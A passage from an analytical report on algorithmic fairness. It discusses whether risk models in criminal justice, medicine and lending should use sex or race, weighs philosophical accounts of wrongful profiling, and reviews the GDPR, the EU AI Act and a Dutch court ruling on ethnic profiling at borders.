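Some places already use sex-specific tools. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Wisconsin, whose supreme court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A separate model for women can do more than subtract two points from every score, because it can learn that a prior arrest or a drug problem predicts reoffending differently for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel also report anecdotal evidence that some judges mentally discount women's scores when the tool doesn't account for sex. A sex-specific tool at least gives every judge the same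 adjustment.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that openly sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts, because people may conclude that judges hold men and women to different standards. They think this complaint applies more strongly to scores that ignore sex. Biased arrest records are another problem for sex-specific scores. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offense, part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing, and a sex-specific tool would raise men's risk scores relative to women's because of it.

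### Diabetes screening

Medical screening is a simpler case because patients and doctors mostly want the same thing. A blood test can detect diabetes early, but it takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people whose risk is high enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel used a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race.

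Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model that ignores race therefore underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Doctors who apply the recommended threshold of 1.5% to its scores in effect test white patients once their actual risk reaches 1%, but Asian patients only once theirs reaches 3%.

A model that uses race corrects this but fails equalized odds. At a threshold of 1.5%, it recommends the test for 79% of Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of white Americans who do not. Equalizing such rates would harm patients in both groups. To screen 75% of each group, for example, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. They would then miss Asian patients with a substantial risk and test white patients who have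 little to gain. In lending, equal rates at least benefit borrowers in the disadvantaged group who would repay, but it is hard to find anyone who would benefit from them in diabetes screening.

Using race clearly makes the predictions better, but it improves patients' care much less. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, measured the benefit to patients with a simple formula. If a test costs 1 unit and finding a case of diabetes is worth 70, the expected gain from testing someone with risk p is

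$$70p - 1$$

This is zero at a risk of about 1.4%, so a threshold near 1.5% makes sense. Coots and colleagues then compared the decisions that models with and without race would produce for about 18,000 people, valuing one unit at $100.

| Group | Same decision with or without race | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
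| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

Asian patients gain because more of them get a test they need, while white patients gain because fewer of them get an unnecessary one. The average gain is small even for Asian patients, because only 16% of them get a different decision and each of those gains little. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% under the race-blind model actually have a risk of about 2%, so missing the test costs each of them 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 units, or $40.

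This pattern holds whenever a threshold balances costs and benefits, because a patient at the threshold by definition has nothing to gain or lose from the test. Better predictions mostly change decisions for people near the threshold, who have little at stake.

The race-blind model's scores were still inaccurate after Coots and colleagues added family history, income, insurance, waist size and several other features.

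*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) analyzed data from 477,558 patients and found similar results. A diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and black patients, but its measured benefit to Asian patients was only about 0.3% lower than that of a model with ethnicity. Using a prediction model, rather than none, helped every ethnic group.

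### Heart disease and cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to three widely used risk models that include race. To remove race, they calculated the risk each patient would have in every racial group, then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors. A model trained without race implicitly does the same averaging.

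In the table, one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who really has the disease or would develop it.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Patients with the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the model without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
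| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Group that gains most from using race | Black | Asian | Hispanic |

Using race increases the models' benefit by about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. Models that ignore race understate black patients' risk of heart disease, so some of them miss out on statins. They also overstate Asian women's risk of breast cancer and Hispanic patients' risk of lung cancer, so some of these patients get drugs or scans they don't need.

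Coots and colleagues treated the models with race as correct, which probably favours using race. They also could not retrain the race-blind versions with extra features that might have made up for some of the loss. But the gains could be larger than they estimate if early treatment helps some groups more than others.

Using race brings a larger benefit when a treatment is scarce. Suppose there are only enough statins for the riskiest quarter of patients, which raises the treatment threshold to a risk of about 12%. Using race then adds about 80 units per 10,000 black patients to the 533 they would otherwise get, an improvement of 15%. The patients whose treatment now depends on the model are far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so they lose much more from a mistake. In the diabetes example, failing to test someone with a 7% risk loses 3.9 units, nearly ten times as much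 as failing to test someone with a 2% risk. Scarcity also means that some patients lose out, because each black patient who moves up the list takes someone else's place.

### The dispute over race-blind medicine

American medicine has been moving away from using race. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations for heart disease leave it out, and guidelines published in 2026 take the same approach. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who welcomes the change describes finishing a long, careful visit and then reaching the risk calculator's question, "Black, White, or other?" Doctors often had to guess the answer or ask the patient an awkward question.

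The economist Charles Manski takes the opposite view in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He treats race as one more fact that helps predict disease, and argues that leaving it out makes patients worse off whenever it changes which treatment is best for them. Critics of race adjustment ask whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference between groups, but Manski answers that a prediction doesn't need one. He accepts that many patients find the use of race offensive, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let this stop efforts to make risk estimates more accurate.

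Others worry that including race in a medical formula encourages doctors and patients to believe in inborn differences between races, when much of the difference in disease may come from how people live and how others treat them. Coots and colleagues do not settle this argument, but their figures help in judging how much harm it would take to outweigh the benefit of using race. If using race adds only two units of benefit per 10,000 people, even a small loss of trust in doctors could outweigh the gain. Where treatment is scarce, the loss of trust would have to be much greater to do so.

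Some groups may also have more at stake than these averages suggest. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, 36% of black patients and 21% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimate that dropping race from their model would understate the risk of a typical black patient by about 3 percentage points. They based this estimate on the model's weight on race, but a model retrained without race would shift some of that weight to correlated features, so the real error would probably be smaller.

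PREVENT has an optional deprivation index based on the patient's zip code. The researchers object that a neighborhood average can be wrong about an individual patient, which is also the usual objection to using race.

Race can also help a model correct for uneven medical records. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family history, which doctors use to judge a patient's risk. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a close relative with a disease, but doctors record only half of these cases in the first group and all of them in the second. A patient with a blank record then has an 11% chance of having an affected relative in the first group and no chance in the second. A model given the patient's group can account for this difference, while a model without this information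 assigns the same risk to both and underestimates it for the group with poorer records.

### When the adjustment withholds care

In kidney disease, the adjustment for race worked against black patients. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For many years the standard equations gave black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, and so gives a patient lower priority for specialist care or a transplant.

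Suppose the equation adds 16% for black patients, and the hospital puts people on the transplant list when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient whose blood test gives 18 goes on the list, but a black patient with the same result gets an estimate of 20.9 and has to wait until his kidneys get worse. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review of research, concludes that the adjustment overestimated kidney function in black patients and contributed to delays in joining the waiting list. Some earlier critics had said only that the adjustment might do this.

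Defenders of the race adjustment warned that dropping it could lead doctors to diagnose and treat kidney disease in black patients who do not have it. Hospitals have still largely switched to an equation without race. For someone whose kidneys are failing, underestimating the disease is more serious than overestimating it, so an adjustment that reduces the average error can still do harm if most of the remaining errors affect the patients closest to needing a transplant.

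Including the attribute can also lead a model to repeat past decisions. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. They trained two models to predict which patients doctors would admit, one with race and one without. Both had the same information about age, vital signs, urgency and the patient's main complaint.

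Adding race to a model that predicts hospital admission left its accuracy at 76.8%. But it lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for white patients. Of all the patients doctors admitted, the model identified 59.2%, down from 61.3% without race. If a hospital used such predictions to prepare beds, black and Hispanic patients could wait longer.

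To check that race itself was responsible, the researchers retrained the models with equal numbers from each group and then shuffled the race labels among patients. The differences for black, white and Hispanic patients almost disappeared.

The outcome in this study is a doctor's decision, not a patient's need. The model's lower predictions for black patients could reflect doctors admitting them less readily than equally ill white patients, or they could be justified because black patients were less seriously ill in ways the record does not show. We cannot tell from hospital records alone which explanation is right. Unlike in the family-history example, the outcome itself may be biased, so a model that uses race may reproduce that bias more closely than one that does not.

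### Who gains and who loses

The table shows who is likely to gain and lose when each system uses the attribute instead of ignoring it.

| System | Effect of using the attribute | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian main model | Lowers women's scores | Women just below the limit for group A, who get more support | Women who fall into group C, if the long-term model makes the same deduction |
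| Austrian model for young adults | Raises childless women's scores | Men who compete for the same support | Childless women just above the limit for group A |
| Reoffending scores | Lowers women's scores and raises men's | Women whom judges would otherwise detain | Men just above the new cut-off |
| Diabetes screening | Raises Asian patients' scores and lowers white patients' | Asian patients who need the test and white patients who don't | No group on average |
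| Scarce heart treatment | Raises black patients' scores | Black patients at high risk | Patients of other races who lose their place |
| Kidney function | Raises black patients' estimates | Other patients waiting for a transplant | Black patients close to the limit for a transplant |
| Hospital admission | Lowers black and Hispanic patients' scores | White patients, if beds are scarce | Black and Hispanic patients who need a bed |

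A lower score can help or harm the person scored. It helps a woman in court and may help her at the employment office, but it can keep a black patient from a hospital bed. When an institution has a fixed number of places, giving more to one group leaves fewer for everyone else. Diabetes screening differs because testing one patient does not prevent another from being tested, so better predictions can help both groups. A court could in principle also release low-risk women without detaining more men, but it would then have to accept more crime.

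Even in diabetes screening, including race in the model benefits patients only on average. A white man may skip the test because the model uses his race to lower his estimated risk from 1.6% to 1.2%. If he has diabetes, he loses the chance of early treatment, even though white patients as a group are better off.

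## Moral tests for when a group-based prediction is wrongful profiling

A lender that rejects reliable applicants because of accurate statistics about their group has made no statistical mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether it has wronged those applicants and, if so, how. Some focus on the information the lender used and others on how its decisions affect people, while courts apply their own tests.

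### Every prediction generalizes

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalizing about groups in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* introduces his argument with pit bulls, which made up 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But hardly any pit bulls kill anyone, so a city that bans the breed burdens the owners of many harmless dogs. Schauer thinks that generalizing about a group can still be just, and notes that most people accept it from car insurers.

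Hinsch argues in a chapter of *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) that "Don't judge me by my group!", taken as a general rule, would also stop people from judging others by their past. A lender generalizes even when it looks only at conduct. If it refuses someone with three missed payments, it is relying on what other people with three missed payments went on to do.

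On this view, the test is whether the generalization is sound. Hinsch warns against confusing "most people who do this belong to the group" with "most people in the group do this". For example, pit bulls inflict most fatal dog bites, but most pit bulls never kill anyone. Decision makers should also use the most specific group they can. If many people in a neighborhood default on loans but self-employed women there rarely do, a lender that knows an applicant is one of those women should use their default rate.

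The statistically optimal predictor meets this standard as well as any predictor can. But accuracy doesn't explain why people object to some sound generalizations and not others. Mogensen, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans said police should never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding whether to stop drivers. Yet many people accept higher car insurance prices for young men. People don't choose their race, age or sex, so lack of choice alone can't explain the difference.

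### Harm that comes from older injustice

Risse and Zeckhauser's 2004 article *Racial Profiling* defends some police use of race. They assume that race is correlated with certain crimes, and that using it prevents more crime than other measures with the same cost and disruption. If either assumption is false, they see no case for profiling. They also condemn police abuse and searches of minorities that go beyond what helps reduce crime.

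Critics such as the legal scholar Randall Kennedy point to the resentment and distrust that profiling causes. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm is "expressive", meaning that it stems mainly from the harm done by other practices. They give the example of a store that takes 45 minutes to process a credit application. A white customer sees incompetence, while a black customer who has met discrimination elsewhere may reasonably suspect it here too.

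They offer two thought experiments. In an America without racism, they think, police could use race in investigations without causing resentment. If America banned profiling but changed nothing else, they expect resentment would hardly fall. They conclude that anyone weighing the harms and benefits of profiling should count only the harm that profiling itself adds, which they believe is modest.

This reasoning can excuse too much. Suppose ten practices each add little harm as long as the other nine continue. Nobody would have much reason to stop any one of them, even though stopping all ten would greatly improve people's lives. Risse and Zeckhauser answer that their argument covers only practices with a real benefit, such as less crime. But lenders and employers can also point to benefits from using race.

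Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, objects that usefulness isn't enough to justify profiling. He imagines a society where platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that doctors there would not be justified in profiling them. Hosein (2018) also treats expressive harm as central but is less permissive. He argues that profiling African Americans or Muslims is impermissible even if it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible, because the groups' histories and social positions differ.

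The defence is weaker for lending than for policing. Risse and Zeckhauser limit it to security, where officers often have to decide quickly or choose among large numbers of people. In most other areas, they expect a strong case for using much more information about each person. In Scenario I, with better records, group membership would decide the outcome for far fewer applicants.

They also argue that a society can fairly ask some people to bear more of the burden of a public good, as when it drafts only young men or builds a runway near certain homes. One of their conditions is that other people bear similar burdens for other public goods. A group that faces extra suspicion from the police, lenders and employers could reasonably deny that this condition holds.

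### Treating people as individuals

Many critics of profiling say it fails to treat people as individuals. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss a college admissions officer, Parker, who barely looks at the CV of an applicant named Muhammad before discarding his application. Parker infers Muhammad's race from his name and believes crime is more common among people of that race.

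The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen would say that Parker used too little information. On his account, treating someone as an individual means considering all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Lecture slides from Data Responsibly quote his qualification that information is costly, so relying on generalizations can be justified overall even though some people will get treatment they don't deserve.

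Under this account, the optimal predictor in Scenario I, which uses both the record and the group, is acceptable, and a lender is at fault if it knows an applicant's group and leaves it out of the prediction. This is strange because people who ask to be treated as individuals usually want the lender to ignore their group.

Benjamin Eidelson (2020) objects that the account turns a complaint about disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. He points out that the owner of a gentle dog from a dangerous breed can also ask for an individual assessment. The owner wants an accurate decision and isn't claiming that anyone disrespected the dog's individuality.

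In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson bases the duty on respect for autonomy instead. A decision maker should give due weight to the choices through which people have shaped their lives, and remember that their future conduct is up to them. Parker fails to do this because he treats Muhammad's group membership as settling how Muhammad will behave. The account still permits generalizing. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them.

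The optimal predictor can therefore pass this test too, if it gives a person's record the weight it deserves. Svea Ekonomi would fail because it relied on group statistics and did not look into the applicant's income. The case is harder when a lender has very noisy records, because it may weigh each record correctly and still decide nine cases in ten by group. If the lender could not reasonably have learned more, applicants have little to complain about on Eidelson's account.

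Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right basis for treating people as individuals, since wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but does not necessarily ignore their individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means paying attention to their agency, which includes what they believe, want and intend. This can require attention to groups, because people sometimes act together. Members of a committee, for example, may share responsibility for its decision. But women do not act together merely by being women, so a lender that judges someone by sex or race alone learns nothing about that person as an agent.

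In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues that every version of the idea that wrongful stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals either misses some cases of wrongful stereotyping or fails to explain why they are wrong.

Mogensen offers a principle that does count against the optimal predictor. It is wrong, unless something outweighs it, to treat a person worse because of a judgment about what they deserve when two further conditions hold:

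1. The judgment relies on a trait for which the person is not responsible.
2. The person is also not responsible for the fact that others use the trait against them.

The second condition explains why police may look for a South Asian suspect after a victim describes a South Asian mugger. If the man they stop is the mugger, they are looking for someone of his ethnicity because of what he did. The principle also allows a director to cast a black actor in a black role, because the director isn't using race to judge anyone's talent.

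If a judgment that someone will probably default counts as a judgment about whether they deserve a loan, the lender in Scenario I violates the principle whenever it rates a person lower because of their group. Mogensen thinks this wrong is minor by itself and good reasons can easily outweigh it. He explains why racial profiling is serious by looking at how it relates to everything else that happens to the same people.

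### Demeaning messages and repeated injustice

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that racial profiling is wrong because it demeans people. In the United States, a police policy of stopping black drivers more often expresses a statistical claim, but given the country's history, it also conveys that black people are naturally inclined to crime. By the same reasoning, a lender that found a difference between left-handed and right-handed borrowers could use it without demeaning anyone.

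Secret profiling is difficult for this account, because a policy nobody knows about doesn't seem to send a message. Yet Mogensen quotes the philosopher David Boonin's observation that virtually everyone who opposes racial profiling would think it immoral even if the police kept it secret. The problem also arises in practice. In the 1990s, American airports began screening passengers by computer, using a profile whose details the government mostly withheld, although officials said it didn't include race. Applicants often know as little about a lender's scoring model.

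Secret profiling can still lead to frightening and humiliating stops. Mogensen replies that other policies also lead to such stops without seeming wrong in the same way. For example, a new law on turn signals might lead police to stop more black drivers if those drivers had less experience with such a law. Eidelson accepts that harmless secret profiling would face no substantial objection in some imaginable situations, but he sees no persuasive case for it in practice.

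Eidelson distinguishes disrespect in a decision maker's own attitude from disrespect that comes from the meaning society gives an action. If a useful practice is disrespectful only in the second sense, changing its meaning may be better than abandoning it. Explaining that a medical score includes race to correct for poor records might change what the score conveys, but a bank would find it harder to present a racial penalty as respectful.

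Hellman has also argued that people have a moral reason not to compound earlier injustice. Suppose a life insurer charges women more if their partners have beaten them, because abused women are more likely to die young. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it adds to the harm by charging the victims more. This objection applies even if the insurer keeps its formula secret and doesn't use sex as a factor.

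In lending, Hellman's objection would apply to the optimal predictor if past injustice explains why one group repays less often, and to a score based on wealth if injustice explains why that group is poorer. People who think proxies can be as bad as the protected attribute will see this breadth as an advantage. But past injustice affects income, education and health too, so a lender that refused to use any such information could hardly estimate risk. The lender may also ask why it should pay for wrongs that others committed. The objection therefore works better as a reason to weigh against others than as a ban.

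Mogensen develops a related idea from Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire could hold the bird but all the wires together can. Similarly, a bank's use of race may do little harm by itself but be seriously wrong as part of a pattern that shuts people out of loans, jobs and housing. Mogensen therefore blames profiling more because of the surrounding injustice, whereas Risse and Zeckhauser blame it less.

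### Unreasonable burdens

Hinsch thinks the wrong in discrimination lies in the burdens a practice imposes rather than in the trait itself. In his view, a practice that many employers follow is wrongful discrimination if its benefits cannot justify its burdens, when the interests of the people it disadvantages get at least as much weight as anyone else's. The special burden arises because many employers follow the same rule. If only one employer in town refused to hire women, he would call this morally objectionable but not discrimination, because the women could easily find work elsewhere.

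This test requires a comparison with the alternatives. For Scenario I, which had 1,000 applicants in each group, the table shows how many good payers the lender refuses under the optimal rule and under equalized odds.

| | Group +1 | Group −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Equalized odds | 140 | 19 | 159 |

Equalized odds prevents 41 refusals of good payers in group −1 but adds 120 refusals in group +1. If every refusal counts equally, the optimal rule imposes the smaller burden. Ignoring the extra bad loans, equalized odds is better only if a refusal in group −1 counts almost three times as much as one in group +1. That weighting could be reasonable if people in group −1 are poorer and have fewer other ways to borrow. Hinsch allows extra weight for disadvantaged groups but doesn't say how much, and he accepts that reasonable people will disagree.

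He also proposes an index of how fair a profile's procedure is. For a lender trying to identify defaulters, it is

$$\beta \times \text{share of defaulters refused} - \text{share of good payers refused}$$

where β sets how much catching defaulters matters compared with sparing good payers. With β = 1, the optimal rule scores 0.84 across all applicants and the record alone scores 0.68. Within each group, however, the optimal rule scores only 0.48, while the record alone still scores 0.68. The optimal rule does well overall because most defaulters are in group −1, where it refuses nearly everyone. The index therefore can't settle which rule is fairer until someone decides whether to calculate it separately for each group.

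### What equalized odds can detect

Equalized odds compares errors, so it cannot show whether a lender gave due weight to someone's choices or sent a demeaning message. Hinsch's account comes closest to equalized odds because the burdens it covers include wrongful refusals.

Castro argues in *Just Machines* that statistical criteria such as equal error rates and calibration check only whether a rule applies to everyone impartially, and that impartiality is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding wrongful bias. He describes a school district that calls back only applicants from colleges whose graduates have raised pupils' test scores. Minority teachers tend to work in poorly funded schools, where scores are hard to raise, and the favoured colleges aren't diverse. The district can therefore apply its rule impartially and still treat minority applicants unfairly.

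In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as each person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

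In his example, each room contains 20 people, and the results match the chances on the labels exactly.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate: coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

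The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, including demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds. The violations arise because Room A has more coins whose results are easy to predict, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. Base rates can't be the cause, since they are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for a fair prediction.

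Hedden admits that rooms differ from races or sexes because room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't affect anyone's coin. But one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the example uses the wrong kind of prediction. A coin's label describes that coin alone, while a lender's estimate for one person comes from data about other people. Equal error rates might be necessary for fairness when predictions rely on data about other people, even if they aren't for the coins.

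Hedden gives a partial answer when he also imagines assigning real people, with any calibrated prediction of their conduct, to the rooms at random. Those predictions could come from data about other people, and the error rates could still differ between rooms without the predictions being unfair to anyone because of their room. But random assignment would give two large rooms nearly the same mix of people, so a lasting gap between large social groups has some other cause, which may be unjust.

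Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman defends using them this way. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because a difference may mean that the decision maker cares more about avoiding one kind of mistake in one group than in another. Under the optimal rule in Scenario I, a defaulter in group +1 is 22 times as likely to get a loan as a good payer is to be refused. In group −1 the ratio is reversed, so it looks as if the lender trusts group +1 and is suspicious of group −1.

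Yet the lender weighs the two mistakes equally in both groups, approving anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The wealth score in Scenario II produces the same ratios without using group membership. Hellman's comparison gives an investigator good reason to ask how the lender reached its decisions, but answering that question requires other evidence.

### Verdicts on the four scores

The table shows what each moral account implies about the four scores from Scenarios I and II, assuming that group −1 is disadvantaged. The verdicts are this report's inferences, since the accounts' defenders did not discuss these scores.

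| Account | Record plus group (uses group, fails equalized odds) | Wealth (ignores group, fails equalized odds) | Wealth minus group (uses group, satisfies equalized odds) | Record alone (ignores group, satisfies equalized odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound generalization | Acceptable | Acceptable | Gives up accuracy | Gives up accuracy |
| Use of all available information | Passes | Passes | Arguably passes | Fails if the lender knows the group |
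| Respect for people's choices | Passes if the record gets due weight | Fails if the lender ignored evidence of conduct | Fails if the lender ignored evidence of conduct | Passes |
| Mogensen's principle | Minor wrong | Depends on responsibility for wealth | Depends on responsibility for wealth | Passes |
| Demeaning message | Wrong if it stigmatizes the group | Usually passes | Depends on what people take it to mean | Passes |
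| Compounding injustice | Objectionable if injustice lowered repayment | Objectionable if injustice caused the wealth gap | Less objectionable | Less objectionable |
| Unreasonable burdens | Depends on the stakes | Same as record plus group | Depends on the stakes | Same as wealth minus group |
| Calibration within groups | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The accounts come closest to agreeing that using the record alone is not wrongful profiling, though some still fault it for wasting information. It also fails calibration, the one statistical criterion that Hedden thinks may be necessary for fairness, because people with the same record repay at different rates in the two groups. Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which unlabelled coins have a 10% chance of heads in one room and 30% in the other, so only an algorithm that uses the room can be calibrated. If he had to choose, he would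 be inclined to keep calibration and give up blindness to the group.

The accounts disagree more sharply when the lender adds the group to the record. Defenders of sound generalization see a better estimate, while Hellman may see an insult or a repeated injustice. If the score uses wealth instead, the lender doesn't judge anyone by group, but people in group −1 bear the same burdens as under the record-plus-group score. Someone who objects to profiling because of what the lender considers will treat the two scores differently, while someone who objects because of those burdens has little reason to.

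### Using the group to equalize errors

The disagreement is greatest over the score wealth minus group. Under this score, the lender refuses an applicant in group +1 who has an 86% chance of repaying and approves one in group −1 who has a 14% chance. The first applicant can complain that the lender expected them to repay but refused the loan because of their group. Kennedy's principle that public authorities should judge individuals by their own conduct, and not even partly by racial generalizations, would support a similar complaint against a public lender.

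Mogensen's principle gives the applicant less support, because the lender uses the group to change who is harmed by its mistakes, not to infer that this person is unreliable. Many people who oppose racial profiling also support affirmative action, as Mogensen does, so they can't be objecting to every use of race. Eidelson likewise argues that treating people differently by race does not inherently fail to respect them as individuals. A person can accept both arguments and still think the downsides of this particular correction are too great.

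The reason for the wealth gap matters more to Hellman's argument about compounding injustice. If group −1 is poorer because employers and banks excluded its members, the correction stops the lender from disadvantaging them again because of that exclusion. The argument largely does not apply if the groups are students and retired people, but equalized odds requires the same correction in both cases.

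The correction can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Some of the extra borrowers in group −1 will end up with debts they can't repay. The lower cut-off may lead others to think the group can't meet the usual standard, and Coate and Loury showed that easier promotion can discourage workers from training. Better information or help with repayment would avoid some of these effects.

Hedden would separate the prediction from the decision. The lender could keep the calibrated wealth score and set a different threshold for each group. It would approve the same people as under the correction, so applicants who object to the correction would have the same complaint, but it would not have to misstate anyone's chance of repaying.

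Hedden also suggests changing other policies instead of the algorithm. A city worried about how congestion charges affect poor drivers can keep the charges and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a government could reduce the wealth gap directly and let lenders use the most accurate score. He recognizes that such measures may be politically impossible, and that in some cases there will then be good reason to change even a fair algorithm.

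## How courts and regulators treat group-based prediction

Under European data protection law, a lender profiles its applicants even if it scores them only on their payment records and never learns which group they belong to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The UK uses the same definition, according to *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a guide from the ICO, its data protection regulator. A system can still count as profiling when a human is involved, according to guidance from EU data protection authorities reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

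All four scores from Scenarios I and II therefore count as profiling, which the GDPR regulates but does not ban. A firm needs a legal basis for profiling. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, a central issue in the litigation over Austria's job-seeker model. Its recitals, which explain the rules but are not binding, warn against discriminatory effects. The passage in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* lists traits including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

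Discrimination law is concerned with whether a decision maker relied on a protected trait, or used a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. A border guard who picks out black travellers by eye may well be breaking discrimination law, even though the GDPR's definition of profiling covers only automated processing. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) calls data protection law and discrimination law the most relevant legal tools against discrimination by AI.

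### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit an offence. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not outlaw all crime prediction. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of a police system that uses only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which the ban would probably cover. Another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime.

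The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban. If a police force adds nationality to a file of verified facts about someone's conduct, its system may fall outside the ban even when nationality often changes the result. The lender in Scenario I always considers the applicant's record, yet group membership determines the prediction for almost half of applicants.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. Crime-prediction systems outside the ban count as high-risk, as do most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Developers and users of these systems will have duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they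 now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026 that, according to its *AI Act* (2026), keep the main provisions.

### The Hague ruling on border checks

The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a Dutch police force, checks some passengers arriving from other countries in the Schengen area, where ordinary border controls are not allowed. Its officers look for illegal immigrants and choose whom to stop based on travel routes, behaviour and known migration patterns. They could also use ethnicity, but only together with other indicators and, according to the State, only when necessary.

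Two people and three organizations, including Amnesty International's Dutch section, sued the Dutch State. Officers had stopped one of the two, a man, at Eindhoven Airport in 2018, and the other, a pilot, three times in four or five flights into Rotterdam. A district court rejected their claims in 2021. It thought that ethnicity could sometimes indicate where a person came from, and that random checks would be much less effective. It accepted that ethnicity might occasionally determine whether officers stopped someone, but did not think this made it the most decisive indicator.

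The appeal judges disagreed in the Court of Appeal of The Hague's *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023). They followed the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which they summarized in three steps:

1. **Did ethnicity make a difference?** This is the "but for" test. If officers would not have selected the person but for their ethnicity, with everything else the same, they treated that person unequally.
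2. **Was ethnicity decisive?** If the decision rested on ethnicity "exclusively or to a decisive extent", nothing can justify it.
3. **If it was not decisive, were there "very weighty reasons" for using it?** The State has to prove that there were.

The State argued that ethnicity was never decisive because it was only one of several indicators of equal weight. The court replied that a decision can have several decisive causes. In one of the State's examples, officers know that Vietnamese migrants have been hiding in lorries bound for Britain. At three in the morning, they see two people of Asian appearance walking between parked lorries near the border. The State said that officers could check them because of their appearance in combination with other factors. If the officers would not have checked them without the Asian appearance, that appearance was decisive, even if the time and place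 were too.

The State's claim that it used ethnicity only when necessary weakened its case, because using ethnicity is necessary only if it changes whom officers stop. The State had therefore in effect admitted that ethnicity was decisive, which meant that nothing could justify its use.

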